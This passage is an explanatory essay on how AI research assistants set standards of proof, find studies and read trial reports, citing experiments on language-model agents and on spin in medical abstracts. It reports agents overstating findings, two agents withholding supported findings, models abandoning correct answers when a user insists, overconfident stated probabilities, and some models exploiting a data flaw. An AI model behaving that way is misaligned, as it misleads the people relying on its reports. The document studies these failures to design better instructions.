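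An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the treatment had no effect. Unsurprising data do not show that the treatment has no effect, because a very small trial will rarely produce surprising data even when the treatment does have an effect.

Two results in the table show the problem. The ratio of 0.99 (0.95 to 1.04) has a *p*-value of about 0.66, and the ratio of 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) has one of about 0.36, so a report could truthfully call both "not statistically significant". But the first result rules out any important effect, while the second is compatible with an effect anywhere from 40% fewer cases to 20% more.

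Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, so the researcher starts by assuming an important effect and has to reject that assumption. An effect could be important in either direction, so the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against a true ratio of 0.90 or lower and one against 1.11 or higher. The researcher can report "no important difference" only if the data reject both possibilities.

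The calculation uses logarithms because the uncertainty around a ratio is roughly symmetrical on a log scale. The estimate of 0.99 is 4.1 standard errors above the lower limit and 5.0 below the upper one. At the 5% level, 1.64 would be enough. The estimate of 0.85 is outside the margin, so it cannot pass.

It is simpler to check whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin, which happens exactly when both tests succeed at the 5% level. The table uses 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter.

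Showing that a difference is unimportant can take a lot of data. If 4% of people need an operation, a trial would need about 16,600 people in each group for the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio to fit between 0.90 and 1.11, even if both groups had identical results. The six kidney stone trials had 3,400 people in total. A commissioner who sets such a narrow margin for a rare outcome makes a verdict of "no important difference" almost impossible to reach.

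Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, fixed rules of this kind before grading an experiment on language models. One measure captured how closely models followed an instruction, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (followed it exactly). Moon had decided that an interval wholly below 0.10 would count as a "clear no". The result was 0.037 (0.034 to 0.039), which almost certainly wasn't a chance departure from zero but was far too small to matter.

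Another of Moon's results, 0.068 (0.012 to 0.122), shows why the rule has to be set before anyone sees the result. It was a "clear yes" under a rule that required only the estimate to reach 0.05, but "in between" under a stricter rule that also required the bottom of the interval to reach 0.05. Someone choosing between those rules after seeing the result could have reported either verdict.

### How sure is sure enough

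The standard of proof should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a correct verdict gains *b*, a wrong one costs *c*, and withholding a verdict scores zero. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for giving a verdict is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero when *p*(*b* + *c*) is greater than *c*, so the assistant should commit when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

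If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = *b*), the threshold is 1/2. If the harm is three times the good (*c* = 3*b*), the threshold is 3/4. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same rule with *b* set to 1 and propose telling a model the penalty along with each question.

Withholding a verdict often does harm too, for example by leaving patients on a worse treatment. If that harm is *w*, committing is better when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than −*w*, which lowers the threshold to (*c* − *w*) / (*b* + *c*). With *c* = 3*b* and *w* = *b*, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The two definite verdicts can also have different thresholds, because wrongly supporting an operation may do far more harm than wrongly dismissing it.

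Acting can make sense well before the evidence supports a verdict. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Offering support is worthwhile once the probability of dropping out passes 100/1,100, or about 9%. At 10%, the college should offer help, but a report should not say that the student will drop out. An assistant can likewise write "undetermined, but worth trying" without overstating the verdict to justify the action.

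The *p* in these formulas is the probability that the verdict is right, which a significance test does not provide. Suppose 10 of every 100 treatments that researchers test really work, and their trials detect half of those. At the 5% level, the trials will give false positives for about 4.5 of the 90 that don't work. With 5 correct positive results and 4.5 wrong ones, a positive result is right 53% of the time. That probability just passes the threshold for *c* = *b* but falls well short of the one for *c* = 3*b*.

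The assistant may not know *p* either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a similar scoring rule, which gives a model an incentive to answer only when it is likely to be right but no information about how likely that is.

### Words for each verdict

Santesso and colleagues give GRADE wordings for a reduction and matching ones for a finding of no important difference. At very low certainty, the wording is the same for both.

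| Certainty | Wording for no important difference |
|---|---|
| High | "results in little to no difference" |
| Moderate | "probably results in little to no difference" |
| Low | "may result in little to no difference" |

GRADE's levels have no fixed percentages, so the commissioner has to judge which level is high enough for a verdict. Requiring moderate certainty is reasonable when a wrong verdict would do a few times as much harm as a right one would do good. For an irreversible operation, high certainty may be better.

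Under the moderate standard, "probably reduces" counts as supported. This gives "probably" a clear verdict, which it lacked among the three used in the brain-data test. Low-certainty evidence leaves the claim undetermined, but the report can still include the direction the evidence favors, such as "Undetermined. The tablet may reduce operations."

### One sentence about strictness

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) measured what happens when an assistant receives an explicit standard of proof. Liu used simulated data and so knew in every case whether there was anything to find.

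Four AI agents analysed the same 350 sets of monthly investment returns. Each set covered 700 months and came with eight possible predictors. In 110 sets, none of the predictors was related to the returns. In the rest, one predictor was, but it explained at most 1% of the variation. An agent could make up to 40 calls to run code and try different models. It then reported that its model would forecast better than the historical average, that it would not, or that there was nothing to find. The instructions did not say how much evidence to require.

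Claude Opus 5.5 reported success on 34% of the sets with no signal, GPT-6.1 Sol on 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra on 44% and the older open model Qwen3-32B on 35%. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors it tried, gave a false positive on 8% of them.

When a predictor explained 1% of the variation, Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in 74% of sets and Terra in 84%, against 56% for the conventional test. An analyst who accepts weaker evidence will find more real signals along with more false ones, so Liu loosened the conventional test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. The three commercial agents' detection rates then ranged from 10 percentage points worse than the test's to 11 points better, depending on the method of matching, and every interval for the difference included zero. This does not establish that they were equivalent to the test, because one interval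 for Terra ran from 2 points worse to 24 points better. Qwen3-32B was clearly worse than the test, by 26 points or more.

Liu then added one sentence to the commercial agents' instructions, telling them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". Liu reran Sol and Terra without the sentence for comparison, because OpenAI could have updated the models in the meantime.

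The last two columns of the table score Liu's results using the weights from the threshold formula, assuming 100 sets with a 1% signal and 100 with none. Each real signal reported earns one point, each false positive loses *c* points, and every other answer scores zero.

| Agent | 5% sentence | False positives | Signals detected | Score if *c* = *b* | Score if *c* = 3*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
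| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 34% | 74% | 40 | −28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 3% | 45% | 42 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | 20% | 59% | 39 | −1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | 0% | 6% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | no | 41% | 71% | 30 | −52 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | 1% | 15% | 14 | 12 |
| Conventional test | – | 8% | 56% | 48 | 32 |

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives. For Claude Opus 5.5, it made little difference to the score when both errors were penalized equally, and it turned a loss into a gain when false positives were penalized three times as heavily. For Sol, it removed most of the value of the work unless false positives were penalized heavily. If fewer than half of the sets contain a real signal, as is probably the case in finance, the sentence looks better for all three agents.

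Stricter tests normally detect fewer signals, so it is useful to compare each agent with a conventional test that is equally strict. At Claude Opus 5.5's false-positive rate, such a test would detect about 39% of the signals. Claude Opus 5.5 detected 45%, so its loss of detection was roughly what the stricter standard required. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 25%, but Terra detected 15% and Sol only 6%. Those two agents underclaimed by withholding findings that would have met a much stricter standard than the 5% Liu had asked for.

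The experiment doesn't establish whether the sentence keeps false positives to 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 3 false positives in 110 sets, and the interval around that rate extends to 8%.

The agents also stated how likely their models were to beat the historical average. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the 5% sentence, they reported success exactly when they put that probability at 50% or higher, which is the right threshold when *c* = *b*. But the probabilities were too high. When agents reported success in the main experiment, they stated an average probability of between 59% and 69%, but their models went on to beat the historical average in only 35% to 48% of those cases. With the 5% sentence, the agents kept the 50% threshold in nearly every run and became stricter by stating lower probabilities.

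Liu also tried replacing the agents' final judgment with a fixed statistical test on data from later months, which the agents had not seen. The test kept false positives to 5% or less but detected only 25% to 28% of the signals. It did better than Sol and Terra did with the sentence, but worse than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Hints about the expected answer

Instructions can bias the verdict without mentioning a standard of proof. In another of Liu's experiments, some instructions included a sentence saying that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and others included one saying that a signal was very unlikely. The table shows how often each agent reported success on the same 160 sets.

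| Agent | Told a signal was unlikely | Told nothing | Told a signal was likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

These are not error rates, because some of the sets contained a signal and others did not. A careful analyst would also give earlier research some weight, but the agents had only a sentence about it, and the optimistic sentence increased false positives too. These data had a flaw that let some of Terra's models exploit repeated sequences. When Liu counted every such run in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical results shrank from 53 points to 42.

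A wrong answer already in the conversation also sways assistants. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models passages that contained the answer to a question. In some runs, they first showed the model a wrong answer it had given earlier. When the wrong answer appeared as a confident statement, one model, Nemotron, lost 16 percentage points of accuracy. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 33 points and gpt-oss lost 13.

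When gpt-oss gave up a correct answer because the user insisted, it more often declined to answer than repeated the user's mistake. A leading question can therefore cause underclaiming as well as overclaiming. The safest way to request research is to ask whether a claim is true, without saying what answer is expected. If earlier findings matter, the assistant should receive the studies themselves.

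### Telling a model what mistakes cost

Most models in published tests have responded poorly to instructions that set a threshold, such as "The penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, so answer only if you are at least 75% sure." Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that the penalty for a wrong answer would be between 1 and 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions, and they got more than 10% wrong.

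Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same pattern in models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On very hard exam questions with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09. The model would still have scored higher by answering nothing, because it was too confident.

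Kalai and colleagues gave factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Moon reports that all four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

Giving models an explicit option to abstain can affect how often they decline to answer far more than the threshold does. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

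Much of that silence was unjustified. At the 50% threshold, the models answered only 7% of the questions. Moon compared this with an outside filter that released an answer only when the model's corrected confidence in it was high enough. The filter released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. However, Moon corrected the confidence scores using answers to the same questions, and the filter sometimes did worse when the correction came from a different set. Larger open models reacted less. Phi-4, for example, went from declining 16% of questions to declining 40%. A commissioner who adds "undetermined" to the permitted verdicts should therefore state when the assistant may use it.

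An instruction that works on one model may also fail on another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions when the required confidence was 100%.

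These tests used short questions and mostly older or smaller models, so they are weak evidence about how the best assistants of late 2026 handle a body of research. Liu's agents did respond to a stated significance level, two of them too strongly. Still, the commissioner can avoid relying on the assistant's sense of its own certainty. The commissioner can choose the margin and required certainty based on the consequences of a wrong verdict, then give the assistant a rule that anyone can check against the interval.

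### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge is useful if it makes readers doubt the claims that deserve doubt without reducing their trust in the others. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people, using recorded games in which a person had described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 had picked one. Participants read the model's message and said whether they would accept the move. About 36% of the moves were correct.

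| Message that participants read | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Precise descriptions helped even without hedges, because people could compare them with what the player had asked for. Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers placed them on about half of the wrong moves by using the answer key, which a real assistant would not have.

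When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct moves. People who saw these hedges accepted the moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw the same descriptions without a hedge. The comparison covers few moves and the researchers treated it as descriptive, but it suggests that a needless "may" could lead readers to discard a sound finding.

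Judging puzzle moves is much simpler than reading a research report, so the percentages will not carry over, but a report can use the same two aids. It can give readers something to check by stating the population, the size of the effect and the interval. Each caveat should also appear with the claim it affects, because a general warning at the end casts the same doubt on every claim.

### An instruction to adapt

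This instruction for the kidney stone question is meant to prevent both overclaiming and underclaiming. The figures and the required certainty should depend on the decision.

1. Compare the daily tablet with a dummy pill in adults who have had a kidney stone. Judge two claims separately: (a) the tablet reduces the number who have another stone within three years; (b) it does so by at least 20 per 1,000.
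2. Before looking at results, write down which studies you will include, what you will estimate and how. Report every analysis you run, and allow for all of them when you judge the evidence.
3. Call a claim "supported" if the whole 95% confidence interval agrees with it and the certainty of the evidence is at least moderate. Call it "contradicted" if the whole interval disagrees with it and the certainty is at least moderate.
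4. Call a claim "undetermined" only if you have finished searching and it meets neither condition. Say which requirement it failed and what evidence is missing. If you have not finished searching, say that instead.
5. Withholding a verdict that meets this standard is as much an error as giving one that does not. Do not withhold a verdict on (a) because the size of the effect is uncertain.
6. Give the size of the effect, its interval and the people studied. Write "reduces" for high certainty, "probably reduces" for moderate and "may reduce" for low. Put each caveat next to the claim it affects.

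Researchers have tested some of these elements separately, but not always on research tasks.

| Element | What tests have found |
|---|---|
| Strict standard that allows for every analysis | In Liu's experiment, a similar sentence nearly eliminated false positives but also cut detection, severely for two of three agents |
| "Undetermined" as a named option | In Moon's tests of small models, naming the option greatly increased its use, whatever the threshold |
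| No hint of the expected answer | Liu and Pagadala and colleagues found that hints change verdicts and answers |
| Grading the certainty of the evidence | When Polzak and colleagues asked for this as part of a longer instruction, weak models improved and several strong ones got worse |
| Precise descriptions and targeted caveats | Both helped people judge puzzle moves in the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues |
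| Margin and interval rule | Standard statistics, but none of these experiments tested whether an assistant applies it correctly |
| Warning against withholding a verdict | Not tested in any of these experiments |

The warning in point 5 is the main protection against the kind of loss seen in Sol and Terra. It is also the riskiest part of the instruction, because it could cause false positives again in a model that already leans towards definite verdicts, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the brain data. A commissioner can first run the instruction with and without point 5 on a few questions with known answers, including some where the right verdict is "undetermined".

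## Finding and reading studies without copying their authors' conclusions

Once the claim and the standard of proof are settled, an AI research assistant has to find and read the studies. It can cite every paper accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion, because its search may have found mostly evidence for one side, or the authors may have overstated or understated their results.

### How a search becomes one-sided

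An assistant usually opens only some of the documents it could find, and the first ones influence what it looks for next. If the first paper it reads about a kidney stone tablet is favorable, it may search for more about the tablet's benefits and stop before it reaches a trial that showed no benefit. Checking the report's citations would not reveal the omission, because the trial would not be cited.

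In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem by restricting the search to a fixed pool of documents. Each document had a score from −1 (entirely against the claim) to +1 (entirely for it). The average score of the whole pool shows which way the available evidence points, and the average for the documents the assistant opened shows what it would conclude from its reading.

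They tested Open Deep Research, a public agent, using the language model Qwen2.5-32B. The 36 claims came from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset that labels documents as supporting or undermining a claim. For each claim, the agent searched once with a ranking that favoured supporting documents and once with one that favoured opposing documents. The researchers did this three times per claim, giving 108 paired comparisons. Both searches in a pair started with the same query and used the same random draws, so only the ranking could make them differ.

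After the agent had read two documents, their average stance was 0.57 away from the pool's average. In 49% of searches, the average stance of the documents read fell in the wrong category (for, against or neutral). Reversing the ranking moved that average by 0.58. By the fourth search, the agent was writing different queries in 64% of the pairs.

Much of the 0.57 error comes from reading so few documents. Two documents picked at random from an evenly split pool would miss the average by 0.5. The shift of 0.58 is better evidence of one-sided searching, because the two searches differed only in the ranking. But the researchers deliberately built rankings that favoured one side, so an ordinary search engine may sway an agent less. The effect was also smaller in medicine, where reversing the ranking on 200 questions from systematic reviews moved the average of four opened studies by 0.24.

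### Correcting for the documents nobody opened

Xiao and colleagues also tried to estimate the pool's average from the few documents an agent had opened. Their correction gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose.

Suppose a pool has five supporting documents, each scored +1, and five opposing ones, each scored −1. At each step, the agent has an 18% chance of opening each supporting document and a 2% chance of opening each opposing one. The documents it opens will average +0.8, although the pool's average is 0. The correction divides each score by the size of the pool times the document's chance of being opened. A supporting document then counts as 1/(10 × 0.18), or +0.56, and an opposing one as −1/(10 × 0.02), or −5. The agent opens nine supporting documents for every opposing one, so the corrected scores average zero over many searches.

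A single short search can still give an absurd answer. If the agent opens one document of each kind, the corrected average is −2.2, which is off the scale. The researchers therefore predict every document's score before the search and use the opened documents only to adjust the prediction:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* *p*ₜ)

Here *m̄* is the average predicted score for the pool, *K* is the number of documents opened and *N* is the number in the pool. For the document opened at step *t*, *y*ₜ is the actual score, *m*ₜ the predicted score and *p*ₜ the chance of selection. In the test of the public agent, the researchers limited this estimate to between −1 and +1, then moved it halfway towards *m̄*.

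| Estimate of the pool's average | Average error | Change when the ranking is reversed | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two documents opened | 0.57 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Prediction alone, with no documents opened | 0.24 | 0 | 33% |
| Prediction corrected with the opened documents | 0.23 | 0.07 | 31% |

The prediction accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In a separate test with searches of up to ten rounds, the corrected estimate had a smaller average error than the opened documents (0.31 against 0.41) but was in the wrong category more often (52% against 42%). A much cruder method moved the average of the opened documents three-quarters of the way towards a typical score from other questions, and its error was only 0.24.

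The correction also requires knowing how likely the agent was to select each study, which the person who commissioned the research rarely will, and a fixed pool of studies, which the open web does not provide. Even a perfect estimate of the pool's average would not be enough to draw a conclusion, because the average gives a small, flawed study the same weight as a large, careful one.

A commissioner can ask the assistant to list every relevant study its searches return, mark the ones it opened and explain why it skipped the rest. Xiao and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much the inaccessible studies could matter. Suppose studies are scored from −1 to +1, the accessible ones average +0.4, and the other 30% of the list is behind paywalls. If the missing studies all scored −1, the average for the full list would be 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.02. If they all scored +1, it would be 0.7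 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58.

A commissioner can also run the search twice with the same neutral question, starting one run with queries for evidence in favour and the other with queries for evidence against. If the verdicts differ, the search isn't finished. This comparison should use the uncorrected results because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, a successful correction brings both runs to the same answer, which hides the influence of the search.

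### How trial reports overstate their results

A complete search doesn't help if the assistant then copies a misleading conclusion from a paper. Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2010) looked for spin in trials whose primary outcome, the main result the researchers set out to measure, was not statistically significant. Of 616 trial reports published in December 2006, 72 were eligible for the analysis.

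Spin appeared in the conclusions of 42 of the 72 abstracts (58%, confidence interval 46% to 70%), the results sections of 27, and the titles of 13. The main text was only slightly better, with spin in the conclusions of half the reports. A later review of 93 heart and circulation trials from six leading journals, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 57% of abstracts. Both studies covered only trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, where authors have the most reason to use spin.

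More recently, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The table shows how many trials used each kind of spin, with invented examples. Eleven trials used more than one kind.

| Kind of spin | Trials, of 71 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic language | 20 | "There was an encouraging trend towards fewer operations." |
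| Emphasis on secondary outcomes | 12 | "The tablet reduced pain", in a trial designed to count operations |
| Emphasis on a subgroup | 6 | "The tablet reduced operations in men under 50." |
| Unsupported claim of equivalence | 5 | "The tablet worked as well as the older drug", based only on a nonsignificant difference |
| Blaming the design | 5 | "A larger trial would have shown the benefit." |
| Leaving out outcomes | 3 | No mention of a side effect that the researchers measured |

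If a result is nonsignificant but most of its confidence interval is on the side of a benefit, an assistant can replace "encouraging trend" with "may reduce" and give the interval. It should not delete every optimistic phrase about a nonsignificant result.

### How spin affects clinicians and language models

Boutron and colleagues later tested whether spin changes what expert readers believe. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), they took abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, and rewrote each one without spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or one without.

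On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. Spin seems to have improved their opinion of the treatment even though it made them somewhat suspicious of the study. Given the interval, the effect on their opinion of the treatment could be tiny or fairly substantial.

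In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues gave 30 pairs of these abstracts to 22 language models and asked the same questions. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin. The gap was larger for every model than for the clinicians.

When asked to recognise spin, the models were correct 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct 97% of the time. But even the models best at recognising spin were more influenced by it than the clinicians were, so the researchers tried several ways of drawing the models' attention to it. They also repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin.

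| Instructions to the models | Gap on the cancer abstracts | Gap on the other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier judgement of whether there is spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rate it, given the correct answer on whether there is spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin first, then rate the benefit in the same reply | 1.14 | some reduction, but less than on the cancer abstracts |

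Looking for spin and rating the benefit in one reply worked best on the cancer abstracts, and it does not require a person to label the abstracts first. The weaker results on the other abstracts are hard to interpret because GPT-4o may have removed the spin less thoroughly than the human editors did.

The gap between a model's ratings of abstracts with and without spin can shrink without the model reading the trial any better. One trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. It found precancerous changes in 21.8% of women with the addition and 19.9% without (*p* = 0.143). The abstract with spin emphasized the subgroup of women with mildly abnormal smear results, among whom the figures were 14.4% and 11.4%. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for this version and 3 for the version without spin. When it had to look for spin first, its ratings fell to 4 and 2, which narrowed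 the gap from 4 points to 2. A model that rated every treatment 2 would have no gap, but it would miss every treatment that works. A fuller test would include trials with a clear benefit, to check that looking for spin first doesn't make models understate it.

Spin also remained when models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models that read the rewritten versions rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. An assistant that summarises papers first and compares the summaries later could therefore pass on the spin but leave out the numbers that would expose it.

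All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier and several are small, so current models may do better. A commissioner can check this by giving an assistant both versions of a few abstracts, along with some abstracts from trials that showed a clear benefit.

### Stronger claims in abstracts than in discussions

Assistants often have to rely on abstracts because the full papers are behind paywalls. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, read about 14,000 full articles from eight journals. For each article, the model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions each stated the main result.

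The average rating was lowest for the discussion in six of the eight journals. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals, where the three sections scored about the same. Authors tend to put their caveats in the discussion, so an assistant that reads only the abstract is likely to miss them. An assistant that skips to the conclusions section may miss them too, because authors often stated the result at least as strongly there as in the abstract.

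Thelwall did not check which section matched the evidence, so a weaker claim in the discussion could be an accurate qualification or needless hedging. The study also did not test whether a model given only the abstract writes a more confident summary, and it used one model and journals from one publisher, MDPI. Still, the study's findings are a good reason for an assistant to state when it has read only an abstract and to seek the full text of any study that could change its conclusion.

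### Causal findings in cautious words

Researchers who run observational studies, which don't assign people to treatments at random, often have the opposite habit of asking whether one thing causes another but reporting only that the two are "associated". Some journals require this wording. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of studies of risk factors, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* permits causal language only for randomised trials.

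Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 observational studies from 18 prominent journals. The main word linking the suspected cause to the outcome was a form of "associate" in 46% of abstracts and a form of "cause" in fewer than 1%. Yet 400 abstracts recommended an action, and in 44.5% of those the recommendation implied a causal effect more strongly than the stated finding did.

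An author might write, "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer kidney stones. People who have had a stone should consider drinking more coffee." The advice makes sense only if coffee prevents stones, but the first sentence reports only an association. An assistant that copies the advice adopts a causal conclusion that the author never defended. If it copies only the first sentence, it still hasn't told the reader whether coffee prevents stones.

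Cautious wording doesn't reliably make readers cautious. In experiments in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, people rated a study's design and analysis more highly when its abstract used ambiguous statistical language than when it used plainly causal language. They also thought the ambiguous version supported policy recommendations at least as well. Haber and colleagues argue that vague wording also protects authors from criticism, because someone who never claims an effect doesn't have to defend the assumptions behind it.

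But the caution is often warranted. Coffee drinkers may drink more fluid, which could explain why they get fewer stones. Haber and colleagues did not assess the strength of each study's evidence, so their figures show a mismatch between findings and advice but not which was wrong. In some of those papers, the authors should have dropped the recommendation. In *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024) still prefer randomised trials for causal questions, but think that a well-conducted observational study may support a causal interpretation if strong assumptions hold.

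When a study's authors are cautious about causation, whoever uses the study next often has to decide how to word its findings. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, which examined diabetes guidelines, notes that this caution leaves guideline writers to decide whether a causal claim is justified. An AI research assistant faces the same decision, so it should establish whether the study's authors were trying to estimate an effect, which other explanations they accounted for and which they could not. It can then word its conclusion to match the certainty of the evidence.

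The assistant might write, "Coffee drinkers had fewer stones, but the study did not account for how much else they drank, so we can't tell whether coffee prevents stones." Observational studies of bicycle helmets found a very large effect, so it could write that helmets "probably reduce head injuries" even if every paper uses the word "associated".

Copying the word "associated" from a randomised trial can understate the evidence, because the design supports a causal conclusion when the trial compares the groups that researchers formed at random. Haber and colleagues also looked at 105 trials for comparison, and "associate" was the most common linking word there too, appearing in 16 of them.

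### Extracting the result before reading the conclusion

An assistant can protect itself from both overstated and understated conclusions by reaching its own first:

1. Find the planned primary outcome, preferably in a protocol or registration that predates the results. If the paper treats a different outcome as the main one, record the change.
2. Put the numbers in a table: how many people took part, who they were, how long the researchers followed them, and the estimate and interval for the primary outcome. Add harms and the other planned outcomes, including those that the abstract leaves out.
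3. Write a verdict from the table alone, using the standard of proof set before the search.
4. Read the authors' conclusion and discussion. Compare their claims with the verdict on direction, size, certainty, population and cause.
5. Explain any difference. If the authors give a good reason that the table missed, such as a fault in the measurements, revise the verdict. Otherwise keep it and report that the authors concluded something else.

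The verdict in step 3 should come from a separate model call that receives only the table. Telling a model to ignore a conclusion is less reliable, since Pagadala and colleagues found that a wrong answer already in the conversation can make a model less likely to give the right one. Removing the conclusions section is not enough, because spin also appears in titles and results sections. Replacing the drugs' names with "treatment A" and "treatment B", as Boutron and colleagues did for their clinicians, may also help by preventing the model from recalling what it has read about them.

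None of the experiments above tested this whole procedure. The closest was Yun and colleagues' instruction to look for spin before rating the benefit, which did not ask the model to extract the numbers first. The procedure also depends on accurate extraction, so a person should check the primary outcome and its interval against the paper for any study that could change the verdict.

### A worked example

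One abstract used in both spin experiments reports a real trial of two breast cancer drugs. In *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole*, Osborne, Pippen and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 400 postmenopausal women to monthly injections of fulvestrant or daily anastrozole tablets. All had advanced cancer that had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again, and half the women were followed for at least 16.8 months.

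The first four rows of the table come from the original abstract. The last two come from the version that Boutron and colleagues rewrote to remove spin, which Yun and colleagues reprint.

| Outcome | Fulvestrant | Anastrozole | Comparison (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression (primary) | 5.4 months | 3.4 months | Hazard ratio 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14) |
| Tumour responded | 17.5% | 17.5% | No difference |
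| Tumour responded, or disease was stable for at least 24 weeks | 42.2% | 36.1% | 6.1 points more (4.0 fewer to 16.4 more) |
| Duration of response, counting all patients | – | – | 1.35 times as long (1.10 to 1.67) |
| Median time to treatment failure | 4.6 months | 3.3 months | Hazard ratio 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19) |
| Deaths by the time of the analysis | 35.4% | 33.5% | – |

Cancers progressed at an 8% lower rate with fulvestrant than with anastrozole, but the confidence interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher. This result therefore doesn't establish whether fulvestrant delays progression longer.

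Whether the trial supports the claim that fulvestrant is at least not much worse depends on the limit the commissioner set in advance. The trial would support the claim if a rate up to 25% higher was acceptable, but the claim would be undetermined if the limit were 11%.

An assistant working from the table could write: "This trial did not establish which drug delays progression longer in postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed on hormone treatment. Responses lasted longer with fulvestrant, but duration of response was a secondary outcome."

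Osborne and colleagues concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" as anastrozole, with results "slightly favoring" it. Several things explain the gap between the two conclusions:

- A nonsignificant difference became a claim of equivalence. Robertson, Osborne and colleagues, in *Fulvestrant versus anastrozole for the treatment of advanced breast carcinoma*, combined this trial with a similar one and explain that the researchers had designed both to show that fulvestrant was better. They tested whether it was no worse only retrospectively.
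- The median times suggest a gain of two months, far more than a hazard ratio of 0.92 would suggest. A median describes one point in the follow-up, while the hazard ratio draws on all of it. In the combined analysis of 851 women, the difference between the medians was 1.4 months.
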